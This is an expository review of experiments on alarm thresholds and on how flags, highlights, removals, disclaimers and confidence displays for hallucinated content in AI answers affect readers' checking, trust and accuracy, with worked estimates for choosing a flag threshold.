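Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, varied an alarm system's precision from 10% to 90% in four experiments with 256 people. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant, ordering supplies while the alarm system inspected containers. The alarm caught 80% of faulty containers and also went off for 40% of good ones. The researchers varied its precision by changing how many containers were faulty. At 10% precision, about 5% were faulty, the same base rate as in the running example.

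The 56 people in the first experiment could not check whether an alarm was correct. By the second half, they responded to about 16% of alarms when precision was 10%, and to almost all when it was 70% or 90%. Of the 35 people whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine in ten, 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all. An unnecessary repair carried the same penalty as a missed fault, so a person who couldn't check did best by ignoring every alarm when most were false.

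The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared in the second experiment, in which 80 people could check a container before deciding. A check took about eight seconds and interrupted the ordering task, but people checked most alarms even when nine in ten were false. They made the right decision on 98% of alarms at 10% precision and 95% at 30%, but on only 82% at 70%, where they skipped the check more often. In a third experiment, checks took about 14 seconds, and only three of 60 people ignored more than 80% of alarms. Adding another task in the fourth experiment affected the results, so whether people are willing to check probably depends on how busy they are.

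These results favour the low threshold in the running example, which has a precision of 30%. Compliance would have to fall by half to cancel this threshold's advantage, and it fell by much less than that when people could check. But among people whose alarms were right half the time or less, those who could check completed about 19% fewer orders than those who couldn't.

In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues found no sign that false alarms reduced reliance. When the system's green lights were right at least 86% of the time, people accepted nearly all of them, however many false alarms they had seen. This conflicts with the result from the gauge task. One possible reason is that the plant alarm, at 10% precision, was silent for more than half of the containers, while the gauge-task aid was silent in only a tenth of trials.

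Average compliance can also hide large differences between people. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 students look for threats in photos while steering a simulated drone, with alarms that were right 70% of the time. The share of alarms that students followed without looking at the photos rose from 29% in the first quarter of the experiment to 54% in the last. By the end, few students were near that average, as about 16 followed more than 90% of alarms without looking and about 15 followed fewer than 10%. The second group may have been checking alarms instead of ignoring them. For a product team, an average compliance of 50% could mean that half the readers check every flag and half check none, and a lower threshold would not help those who check none.

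### Experiments that moved the threshold

Lowering a real detector's threshold adds false alarms but also reduces misses, so experiments that move a threshold are closer to the choice a product team faces. Wickens and Colcombe tested two thresholds on separate groups of 12 student pilots, who steered while watching a display for aircraft on a collision course. The neutral threshold gave 10 misses and 10 false alarms per 80 aircraft, and the lower one gave 4 misses and 16 false alarms. Pilots with the lower threshold detected conflicts much better (d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89), and their steering error was about 11% smaller.

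That improvement is surprisingly large, given that the alert's own d′ was only slightly higher in the second experiment (1.54 compared with 1.33). Pilots also responded more slowly in some conditions, which gave them more time to see where an aircraft was heading, but Wickens and Colcombe say the benefit remains partly unexplained. Precision fell only from 78% to 72%, and they warn against assuming the same benefit for alerts whose precision is well below 50%.

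In another pair of experiments, with 84 and 48 students, researchers moved an alarm's threshold along a single ROC curve. A low threshold gave the best overall performance, although the researchers had expected a high one to work best. The choice of threshold mattered more when the workload was high. When the workload was low, students responded fastest to true alarms at the highest threshold, but this didn't make up for the events that the alarm missed.

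An experiment with 60 people in the simulated chemical plant had the opposite result. The lenient alarm had a precision of 43% and the strict alarm 69%. Used alone, the lenient alarm would miss one or two of the 30 faulty containers in every 100, and the strict alarm would miss about eight. Yet people with the strict alarm missed the fewest faults. They all followed it exactly, while most people with the lenient alarm responded to only some of its alerts.

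This is the clearest laboratory case of a low threshold failing because people stopped acting on alerts. But the participants couldn't check alerts, and the penalty for missing a fault was no larger than the penalty for an unnecessary repair. With equal penalties, an alarm that is right 43% of the time isn't worth following. If the penalty for a miss had been 20 times as large, participants would have had good reason to respond to every alert, and the low-threshold alarm might have performed better.

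### How the best setting depends on the user

Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, tested three simulated AI assistants on 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game that helps Alzheimer's research. Players watch videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood is flowing or stalled. Half the videos in the experiment showed a stall. Every assistant was right 75% of the time, but they made different errors. One caught 95% of stalls and recognised 55% of flowing vessels, another caught 55% of stalls and recognised 95% of flowing vessels, and the third scored 75% on both.

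Across all players, accuracy rose from 66% to 73% with an assistant, and the differences between the three were not significant. The setting mattered for one group:

| Players' accuracy without AI | Number of players | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| About 51% | 16 | Rose to 67%, with no significant difference between assistants |
| About 68% | 33 | Rose to 80% with the assistant that caught most stalls, and to 70% and 72% with the others |
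| About 88% | 9 | Stayed at 88% |

The likely reason is that the assistant that caught nearly every stall made up for the players' main weakness. Without help, players recognised about 75% of flowing vessels but only 57% of stalled ones. They could also often tell when this assistant was wrong, accepting about a third of its wrong suggestions, compared with about half of those from the assistant that missed many stalls.

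By the same reasoning, a low threshold should suit readers who are better at recognising true statements than at noticing false ones, as many readers of fluent AI text probably are. But the evidence is thin, because only eight players in the middle group used the most helpful assistant. Stalls were also far more common than hallucinations usually are. A detector with the most helpful assistant's rates would flag 45% of correct statements, and if 5% of all statements were false, about 10% of its flags would be correct.

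### Graded alarms

Another experiment with 60 people in the simulated plant compared a single-level alarm with a two-level alarm that divided the same alerts into weak warnings and strong alarms. Per 100 containers, the two-level alarm gave 52 weak warnings and 16 strong alarms, and 14 of the strong alarms were right. When people couldn't check, they responded to 99% of the strong alarms and 31% of the weak warnings, compared with about two thirds of the single-level alerts. They also made fewer wrong decisions with the two-level alarm.

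When people could check the alerts, single-level and graded alarms led to equally accurate decisions, but the graded alarm saved time. People checked 92% of single-level alerts and 92% of the graded alarm's weak warnings, but only 37% of its strong alarms, and they completed more of their other work with the graded alarm. This saving may be less welcome for hallucination flags, because a reader who accepts a strong flag without checking may reject a true statement.

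The later experiment with the strict alarm also tested alarms with two and three warning levels, and its results were less favourable to grading. The strict alarm gave the best results. The two-level alarm was not significantly better than the lenient single-level alarm. The three-level alarm was better than the lenient one, but 10 of its 14 users ignored most of the weakest warnings, which made it work much like the strict alarm.

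Wickens and Colcombe found that a graded alert increased steering error by about 7% in their first experiment. The alert's middle level covered aircraft that would pass three or four miles away, on either side of the limit for a conflict. Pilots found these cases the hardest to judge, so the extra level may have added work without making the decision easier.

Readers who set the threshold themselves may not choose well. *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* (2017) concludes that users often can't identify the best setting, partly because the information they need is hard to collect.

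### Differences between alarms and AI text

Participants in most of these experiments quickly learned how good their alarm was. A screen flashed green or red after every trial in the gauge task, and the chemical plant experiments included a training block with feedback. Someone reading AI text usually learns whether a flag was right only by checking it. At the low threshold, about 35% of readers would find no error behind the first three flags they checked, compared with about 3% at the high threshold. Readers who then stopped checking would keep underestimating how useful the flags were.

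A product could partly replace this feedback by telling readers how often its flags are right. Manzey and colleagues gave participants the alarm's actual numbers of hits, misses and false alarms before the main trials. Even with feedback, users may not learn from experience alone which error is more common. Most of the Stall Catchers players thought their assistant made as many false alarms as misses, whichever version they had used.

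Misses are probably more harmful in AI text than in the gauge task. Students with the miss-prone aid knew it missed failures, so they watched the gauge and caught about 95% of the ones it missed. A reader who sees no flag on a wrong date may never learn that the detector missed it, and so has no reason to become more careful. The high threshold in the running example leaves 30 errors per 1,000 statements unflagged, and readers are unlikely to find nearly all of them. The miss-prone aid's advantage in the gauge task is therefore weak evidence for a high threshold.

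The time each check takes favours a higher threshold. If a check takes two minutes, checking every flag would take four and a half hours per 1,000 statements at the low threshold and about one hour at the high one. People in the chemical plant kept checking unreliable alarms when each check took 8 or 14 seconds, in blocks of trials that lasted about 13 minutes. They might not have kept checking if each check had taken two minutes and the work had lasted several months.

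## Experiments that flag doubtful passages in AI answers

Researchers have also tested warnings on text written by language models. Usually, one group reads a plain answer and another reads the same answer with the doubtful parts coloured, removed or explained. The results depend heavily on how accurate the flags are and whether readers can check the flagged parts.

### Flags on facts that readers can look up

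In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked people to choose the better of two SUVs for a delivery business, based on the ratio of cargo space to length. Their first experiment had 90 participants and no flags. People using a language model took about 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 minutes for those using a search engine, and were about as accurate on ordinary comparisons. But for one car, the model tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of down. Only 47% of the people using the model got that comparison right, compared with 93% of those using the search engine. Nobody who saw the wrong figure asked about it again, although the figure was very small for a large car.

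The second experiment, with 120 new participants, added flags. The tool highlighted a measurement in red if the model, GPT-3, had given the number a probability of 50% or less. One group saw only these red highlights, another also saw green highlights on the other measurements, and a control group saw none.

| Highlights | Accuracy on the comparison where the model tended to err |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
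| Red only | 53% |
| Red and green | 58% |

On the two comparisons where the model was usually right, accuracy was high in all three groups, so the highlights did not visibly reduce accuracy there. The difference between 53% and 58% means little because it amounts to two people in groups of about 40. An experiment would need about 1,500 people per group to detect a difference of that size reliably.

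The highlights worked mainly by prompting people to make another query. Among those whose first query asked for the whole comparison, 15 of 31 with highlights asked a meaningful follow-up question on the difficult task, compared with 2 of 19 without. Compliance was therefore only about 50%, even though the flags were usually right. At the high threshold in the running example, readers would catch 10 of the 50 errors if they checked half the flags and 18 if they checked 90%.

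The conditions were also unusually favourable. Spatharioti and colleagues gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first in the difficult task. The wrong figure therefore usually had a red highlight, correct figures rarely did, and asking again produced the right answer. In a real product, a flag based on token probabilities would miss errors to which the model assigns high probability, and a second query might repeat the error.

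### Highlights that readers can't check

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had less encouraging results. They recruited 400 people to answer two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam, and to estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that could be right or wrong, and then answered again. They could not ask the model follow-up questions, and the researchers told them not to consult other sources.

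One group saw plain advice, and another saw the same advice with a disclaimer asking them to verify it. A third saw words with a probability below about 37% highlighted in strong red, and words between 37% and 61% in pink. The last group saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it. The table shows how often people switched to the model's answer on the logic questions when it differed from their own.

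| Form of advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With highlights | 52% | 38% |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 37% |

Highlights reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 18 percentage points, but they also reduced acceptance of right advice by 14 points, though the second drop was not statistically significant. Participants' ability to tell right advice from wrong, measured as d′ by the standard formula, rose only from 0.26 to 0.36. The highlights mostly made people more reluctant to take any advice. The same thing happened with the beans, where the share of people who fully adopted an estimate fell from 47% to 30% when it was helpful and from 32% to 23% when it was unhelpful.

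The results probably differ from those of the SUV experiment partly because these highlights did little to show which advice was wrong. Bo and colleagues had the model produce both right and wrong advice for each logic question, and an improbable word in either could just be unusual phrasing. Participants could also act on a highlight only by trusting the advice less, whereas a shopper who sees a red number can ask about it again.

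As a result, a false alarm may lead readers to reject a correct answer rather than spend time checking it. Suppose, as before, that a correct answer saves ten minutes and an undetected error wastes 42. If a flag had the same effect as these highlights, it would save an average of 7.6 minutes on a wrong answer (18% of 42) and lose 1.4 minutes on a right one (14% of ten). The best threshold would then be about 16%, compared with 4.8% when readers always check. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that a product should flag less readily when its readers have no practical way to check.

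People who saw highlights also spent longer on the advice and rated it as less accurate and less helpful. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after wrong decisions about whether to follow the advice than after right ones.

Showing evidence beside an answer may avoid some of these problems. When Nahar and colleagues put web search results beside every answer, participants gave lower ratings only to the hallucinated ones. This approach needs no threshold because the evidence always appears, but it gives readers more to read.

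### General disclaimers and specific warnings

In Bo and colleagues' experiment, the disclaimer was the only change that significantly improved the balance between accepting right and wrong advice. This is surprising because the disclaimer was the same on every answer, so it didn't indicate which answers were wrong. It may have prompted people to reread the argument. The improvement may also have been luck, since the researchers made 12 comparisons of this balance against plain advice across the two tasks, and only this one was significant at the usual 5% level. The disclaimer had no significant effect on the balance in the bean task. Bo and colleagues also doubt that the effect would last once people had seen the disclaimer many times.

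Other evidence on general disclaimers is mixed. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on how people respond to AI errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and least consistent effects. In one experiment, ChatGPT's standard notice made no significant difference to whether medical students took its diagnostic advice. In another, warnings about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of specific false claims. But Nahar and colleagues report that warnings in one of their own earlier experiments helped people tell hallucinations from genuine answers.

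More specific warnings may work better. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people caught more AI errors after reading about where the system tended to fail. In *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI*, Zhu, Chang and Kuik (2025) wrote a warning for the particular problem in each answer. Their participants took an 18-question quiz on US history with the help of AI answers, a third of which were correct. The table shows their accuracy.

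| Warning | Correct AI answer | Subtle error | Obvious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 64% | 56% |
| Standard notice | 97% | 81% | 69% |
| Tailored to the answer | 100% | 89% | 81% |

This was a pilot with only 18 people. If the three groups were equal in size, each percentage comes from six people answering six questions. The differences between groups were statistically significant (p = 0.006), but a few unusually careful or knowledgeable people could have had a large effect. Participants did worse on the supposedly obvious errors than on the subtle ones. Each kind of answer went with a different set of questions, so some sets may have been harder.

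The researchers knew what was wrong with each answer, but a real detector often wouldn't identify the error. One participant asked why the system couldn't just give the right answer "if you know how to warn us".

### Removing doubtful content

In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) tested whether a product should show doubtful content at all. They asked 148 IBM employees to imagine they were journalists and read four AI-written biographies each. Human annotators had labelled every factual claim in the biographies, and about 43% of the claims were wrong. The flags were based on these labels, so they had no false alarms or misses apart from any mistakes by the annotators. After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and could open the person's Wikipedia page to check.

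| Treatment of the biography | Correct judgements | Opened Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | 78% | 58% |
| False content highlighted | 66% | 37% |
| True content highlighted | 78% | 60% |
| False content removed | 86% | 59% |
| False content made vague | 90% | 56% |

The researchers made false details vague by replacing them with broader, true ones, such as "another country in the 1950s" instead of "Paris in 1950". Making false content vague or removing it led to significantly more correct judgements than highlighting it. Participants also rated the AI as more trustworthy when the false content was gone.

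Participants who saw highlights judged statements no more accurately than those who saw no marks (66% versus 78%, not a significant difference), even though treating highlighted content as false and the rest as true would have given the right answer for nearly every statement. The reason is unclear, but they may have misunderstood the highlights or doubted them. They also seemed to open Wikipedia less often, whereas a flag should encourage checking, but this difference was not significant either.

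The test also favoured removal, because participants had little reason to believe a false claim in the question if it no longer appeared in the biography. The labels were also accurate, so removal never deleted anything true. In the running example, a product that removed every statement flagged at the low threshold would delete 95 true statements along with 40 false ones.

The next table shows the estimated time different policies would save readers per 1,000 statements, compared with showing everything unflagged. As before, a check takes two minutes, an undetected error wastes 42 minutes and a correct statement saves ten. The estimates also assume that readers accept any flagged statement they don't check.

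| Policy | Readers check all flags | Readers check half |
|---|---|---|
| Flag at the low threshold | 1,410 minutes | 705 minutes |
| Flag at the high threshold | about 780 | about 390 |
| Remove at the low threshold | 730 | 730 |
| Remove at the high threshold | about 745 | about 745 |
| Remove above the high threshold and flag between the two | about 1,375 | about 1,060 |

Flagging at the low threshold is best if readers check every flag. If they check only half, as in the SUV experiment, it is better to remove the most doubtful statements and flag the moderately doubtful ones. Removal does not depend on readers checking anything, but it makes sense only for statements that are very likely to be false. It would be less attractive if a correct statement were worth more than ten minutes, or if readers could not tell that something was missing. Do and Geyer marked each removal with dots in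 brackets because most people in a small preliminary study wanted to know when the product had removed something.

### How much to highlight

A product that keeps doubtful content can colour every phrase by its score or only the phrases that cross a threshold. Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) compared these designs in *Highlight All the Phrases*, which reports two experiments with a total of 208 IBM employees. Participants saw an answer that contained errors, the source it should have followed, and several versions of the answer with different marks. One version coloured every phrase on a scale from red to green. Another coloured only phrases with a factuality score below 0.5, where 0 meant unsupported and 1 meant supported.

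Participants preferred the version with every phrase coloured. In the first experiment, average trust on a seven-point scale was 2.6 for the plain answer, 3.2 with only the doubtful phrases coloured and 3.3 with every phrase coloured. Participants in that experiment also found the answer easier to check with every phrase coloured than with none, but in the second experiment the difference was not significant.

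These ratings don't show that people caught more errors, because participants made no decisions based on the answers. Higher trust isn't necessarily good either, since about half the content of the first answer was wrong. Do and colleagues point out that people who had initially thought the answer accurate came to trust the system less after seeing the marks, while the others came to trust it more. They suggest that the marks brought trust closer to what the answer's accuracy justified. Some of this change would probably have happened anyway, since people who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a less extreme one next time. Only 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second had initially thought the answer accurate.

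Too many marks can make an answer harder to check. When the researchers coloured individual terms instead of phrases, participants in the first experiment, where the answer had 10 marked terms, found it easier to check than the plain version. In the second experiment, where the answers had 17 or 39 marked terms, participants found them harder to check than the plain versions. This is a reason to use a higher threshold or larger units in long answers. But the units can also be too large. According to Do and colleagues, programmers in a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues found that a single mark for a whole response did not help them locate errors.

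That study, *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, also shows that the usefulness of highlights depends on what they measure. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 30 programmers AI-written code with errors in it. Highlighting the tokens that a programmer was most likely to edit led to faster work and more targeted changes. Highlighting the tokens to which the model had assigned the lowest probability was no better than having no highlights. An improbable token may be part of one of several good ways to write the same code, so highlighting it is often a false alarm. Some participants were confused about why the AI would highlight its own mistakes instead of leaving them out.

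Ranking the doubtful passages is an alternative to a fixed threshold. The *U-Lens* interface (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) groups uncertain content into items to inspect, ranks them by priority and suggests what to do about each. In an experiment, 18 people with limited capacity to check long answers verified more efficiently, directed their effort better and reported a lower workload with U-Lens than with ordinary confidence cues. A ranked list lets each reader stop when the next item no longer seems worth checking, so readers with more at stake can go further down the list. But U-Lens also explained each item, so the experiment doesn't show how much the ranking alone helped.

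### Whether unflagged text gains credibility

Flags could also make readers trust unflagged text too much. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found this with news headlines and called it the implied truth effect. In an experiment with more than 5,000 people, warnings on some false headlines modestly reduced belief in those headlines but increased belief in headlines without warnings. Readers may have assumed that fact-checkers had approved the unmarked headlines. The effect disappeared in a second experiment that also labelled some true headlines "verified", probably because people could then see that unlabelled headlines hadn't been checked.

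Readers are justified in trusting unflagged text somewhat more. In the running example, 5% of all statements are false, compared with 3.1% of unflagged statements at the high threshold and 1.2% at the low one. The extra trust is unjustified only if it is greater than these differences warrant.

Even a moderate effect could matter at a high threshold. Suppose readers notice 20% of false statements when there are no flags. With flags, they notice half of the flagged errors but only 10% of the unflagged ones.

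| | No flags | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found with no implied truth effect | 10 | 16 | 22 |
| Errors found with the effect | 10 | 13 | 21 |

The implied truth effect would cancel half the benefit of flags at the high threshold but only a twelfth at the low one, because the low threshold leaves fewer errors unflagged. This is a reason to choose a lower threshold, or at least to tell readers how many errors the flags miss.

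It is unclear how strong the implied truth effect is in AI answers. The SUV experiment showed no sign of it. On a comparison that the model got right, 5 of 24 people in the groups with highlights asked a follow-up question, compared with 2 of 19 in the control group. But the numbers are small, and most of these people had probably not yet seen a red highlight. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which highlights reduced people's trust in AI search results even when they indicated high confidence. This suggests that any highlight may remind people that AI can be wrong, which would work against the implied truth effect.

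The method in *HoT* (2025) highlights facts in a question and the parts of the answer that rely on them. These highlights helped people recognise correct answers but also made wrong answers more believable. As a possible remedy, the researchers had a second language model rate its confidence in each highlight. It gave a low rating to 13.8% of the highlights in wrong answers and 6.0% of those in correct ones. If 5% of answers were wrong and all answers had similar numbers of highlights, only about 11% of the low ratings would be in wrong answers.

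None of these experiments directly measures the implied truth effect for hallucination flags. A direct test would show two groups the same answer, with one error left unflagged for both groups and other errors flagged for only one group.

### Flags that are wrong

Few experiments seem to have varied how often a hallucination flag is wrong. *The Performance–Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (2026) describes one small test that comes close. Participants first read AI text with several kinds of highlights, then received 20 new items on which half the labels were reversed. They knew that the highlights could be wrong. Quiz results suggest that unreliable highlights may make it harder for people to learn correct information from the text. There was no clear evidence of a change in how often people looked at the reference material or how long they took.

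This experiment tests useless flags rather than a lower threshold. If the researchers reversed half the labels on both true and false items, the highlights had a hit rate and a false alarm rate of 50%, which is no better than chance. Reversing labels also increases both false alarms and misses, which moving a threshold doesn't do. Everyone saw the reversed labels last, on different items, so practice, tiredness or the items could have affected the results. The researchers present the test as exploratory.

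There is even less evidence from professionals. The medical students in the experiment that Blanchard and colleagues describe saw a general notice, not flags on particular statements, and none of the experiments above tested practising doctors or lawyers. Professionals are probably better at dismissing false alarms in their own field, which would favour a lower threshold. But they may also have less time to check, and most of the experiments recorded only people's final decisions, so they don't show whether someone who ignored a flag had first checked the flagged statement.

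## Experiments and surveys: how people read displayed confidence

Instead of a flag, a product can show a confidence level for an answer as a percentage, a label such as "high confidence" or "low confidence", or a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". If the detector's score is calibrated, a hallucination score of 15% can be shown as "85% confident". With a percentage, the product needs no threshold, because each reader decides how much confidence is enough. Labels and phrases still need thresholds, since someone has to decide which answers get which wording.

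### What readers take "85% confident" to mean

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups of medical answers with different confidence displays, including "85%". All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what the figure meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate, as agreement among sources, or as proof that the chatbot had already checked its work. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

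These readings call for different behaviour. Suppose an answer makes seven claims. If 85% is the chance that the whole answer is right, about one answer in seven contains an error. If 85% is the share of claims that are right, nearly every such answer contains an error. A reader who thinks the chatbot has already checked the answer will probably not check it again.

Even readers who interpret the confidence figure correctly may be too easily reassured. If a check takes two minutes and an undetected error wastes 42 minutes, as before, they should check anything with confidence below about 95%.

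People may also confuse the chance of an error with its consequences. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. One respondent said they trusted ChatGPT's information 100% when a mistake would be harmless, but "more like 70-80%" when it had to be correct. Higher stakes raise the reliability a user needs without changing how likely the information is to be correct.

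A more specific label might prevent some of this confusion. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to predict whether someone earned more than $80,000, in most cases with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. One group saw the AI's confidence in each prediction, and another saw how often it had been right about similar people. Both displays helped participants tell when to follow the AI, and the second seemed slightly better. "Right about 85% of similar claims" is harder to misread than "85% confident", but a product can show it only if its developers have labelled records of similar claims.

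### Effects on belief and trust

Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults. Each person saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening (how to care for a snake plant), mathematics (the acceleration of a block) or medicine (the dose of a blood pressure drug). The answer was right or wrong and came with either no display or one of five: a small label, a more prominent label in a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a confident or hesitant sentence.

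On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The difference is about a sixth of a standard deviation. If two people each saw a different version, the one shown high confidence would rate the answer as more accurate only about 55% of the time. Even low-confidence answers scored well above the midpoint, although one of the displays showed the chatbot's confidence as 30%.

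Whether the answer was right made equally little difference. In the same comparison, right answers averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, although one wrong answer was to water a snake plant every day. Participants rated medical answers as less accurate than the others. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence displays also had less effect on medical questions, but for perceived accuracy the difference between topics was not statistically significant.

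The effect could be larger in real use. Participants judged a single static screenshot and had no decision to make, so they had little reason to study the display.

Wording had a clearer effect in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), an experiment in which 301 people each judged 40 answers from a language model. They read the model's explanation for each answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right. With ordinary explanations, people usually overestimated the model's accuracy and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the model's own probabilities. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right.

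Steyvers and colleagues then had the models' explanations include the phrase "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and participants believed the answers more with each step up in confidence. They also simulated a product that chooses the phrase by applying two thresholds to the model's probability. To do this, they kept only participants' responses to explanations that happened to include the phrase the rule would have chosen. In this simulation, participants' estimates were better calibrated than with ordinary explanations and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

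Displays also affect trust once people learn whether an answer was right. When Warren and colleagues revealed this, trust rose by 0.45 points on average after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. They report that confident errors were worse for trust than hesitant correct answers, and argue that displays should therefore be cautious. This comparison is weak evidence about displays because the answers also differ in correctness, and people generally gain trust when an answer turns out to be right. Comparing confident answers with hesitant ones is more useful. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after high-confidence displays and 0.41 after low-confidence ones. Part of this gap probably arises because people trusted the confident answers more to begin with, so their trust had further to fall.

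Real users may be more forgiving than these figures suggest. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 49% of respondents said that hallucinations had not changed their trust in language models, 20% reported a small loss of trust, and 31% reported a large one.

### Effects on checking and on correct decisions

Even if a confidence display changes what people believe, it may not change what they check. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used chatbots at least monthly. Of these, 947 said they verified some answers, 39 said they never did, and 14 said they always did. Respondents mostly checked answers by searching online or looking at the chatbot's sources. One of the least common methods was asking the chatbot how confident it was. But 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health advice, compared with 42% for role-playing and entertainment.

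Two experiments measured agreement, checking and accuracy separately. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedged wording on 404 people, including a group without AI. Villavicencio and colleagues tested three displays of uncertainty on 192 people, 48 of whom saw no such display. Both experiments used difficult yes-or-no medical questions and AI answers that were wrong half the time, and both let people look things up. Each pair of figures in the table compares people who saw plain AI answers with people who saw answers that expressed uncertainty, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

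| Display | Agreed with the AI | Checking | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but" | 81% → 75%* | No significant change | 64% → 73%* |
| "It's not clear, but" | 81% → 78% | No significant change | 64% → 68% |
| Uncertainty of each word | 67% → 73%* | No significant change | 66% → 65% |
| Uncertainty of each reasoning step | 67% → 67% | Fewer link clicks and searches* | 66% → 65% |
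| Uncertainty of the whole answer | 67% → 66% | No significant change | 66% → 62% |

The word-level display, which coloured words by their token probability, increased agreement with right answers from 83% to 89% and with wrong answers from 52% to 57%. Agreement with wrong answers may have risen because most words in any answer have a high probability, so even a wrong answer looks mostly certain. Readers could adjust the threshold for highlighting, but no group had a fixed threshold, so the experiment doesn't show whether being able to adjust it helped.

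The step-level display was a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, each with its own uncertainty. People who saw it clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues warn that readers may use such a diagram instead of outside evidence.

The results for web searches were more favourable. People shown the diagram searched on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right. The 34% is close to the overall search rate without a display, and most of the reduction in searching was on right answers. A good flag should have the same effect. Accuracy didn't improve here, probably because the questions were hard to answer even with a search. One participant reported checking carefully and being very confident, but got only half the questions right.

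The three displays also differed in where their uncertainty information came from. The word-level scores came from token probabilities, while the other two displays used the model's own statements about its uncertainty. The results therefore can't show that the level of detail alone caused the differences.

Hedged wording produced the only significant gain in accuracy in the table. Kim and colleagues added hedges to a random half of the answers each person saw. Participants searched the web more often when an answer began with "I'm not sure, but" (34% compared with 23%), yet they were about equally accurate on hedged and unhedged answers. The hedges seem to have made people more careful in general, rather than showing them which answers were wrong.

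The hedges helped because the AI was wrong half the time. People without the AI got 74% right, so the hedges roughly undid the harm the AI had done. In a product where 5% of answers are wrong, random hedges would mostly make readers doubt correct answers. In the study, the hedges also made people less willing to use the system, with average ratings falling from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale.

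Other experiments also found that better-informed readers don't necessarily make better decisions. In the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, matching the wording to the model's confidence improved people's beliefs but not their own answers. When their answers differed from the model's, participants were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. They could often tell that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know a better one. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) found that showing an AI's confidence reduced overreliance but made people reject more good advice, with no gain in performance. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, describe an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues with a similar result.

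The income experiment is an exception. Behzad and colleagues found that information about the AI's performance led to better decisions. Unlike most readers of AI text, their participants learned after every prediction whether they were right, so they could work out how reliable the AI was at a given confidence level.

### When the displayed confidence is wrong

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the effects of misleading confidence percentages. They asked 126 people to identify cities from photos, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

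| Average confidence shown | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (correct) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

An error of ten points in either direction therefore reduced the AI's benefit by about 40% or more. Only 26% of people with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and only 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident.

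In a second experiment with 126 participants, Li and colleagues disclosed whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave feedback during practice. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI then recognised the miscalibration, but they also lost trust in the AI's answers, which were as accurate as before. They rejected more good advice from the overconfident AI, and the overall results were no better. A product team should therefore correct the scores before showing them instead of warning users that they are too high.

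The confidence that a language model gives its own answers often needs correction. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear difference between models' confidence in their right and wrong answers. Models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. For some wrong answers, confidence was near zero in the user's version and as high as 60% in the model's own. A detector might therefore get better scores by presenting each answer to the model as someone else's, but it would still need calibration on labelled data.

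### Percentages, labels and wording compared

Most of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages to labels because they seemed more exact, especially for medical questions. In the experiment, however, percentages produced the lowest initial trust, significantly lower than small labels or source icons. The differences were small, and none of the displays differed significantly from having no display. Lower trust isn't necessarily a fault, because "30% confident" means that an answer is probably wrong, which users can't tell from "low confidence" alone.

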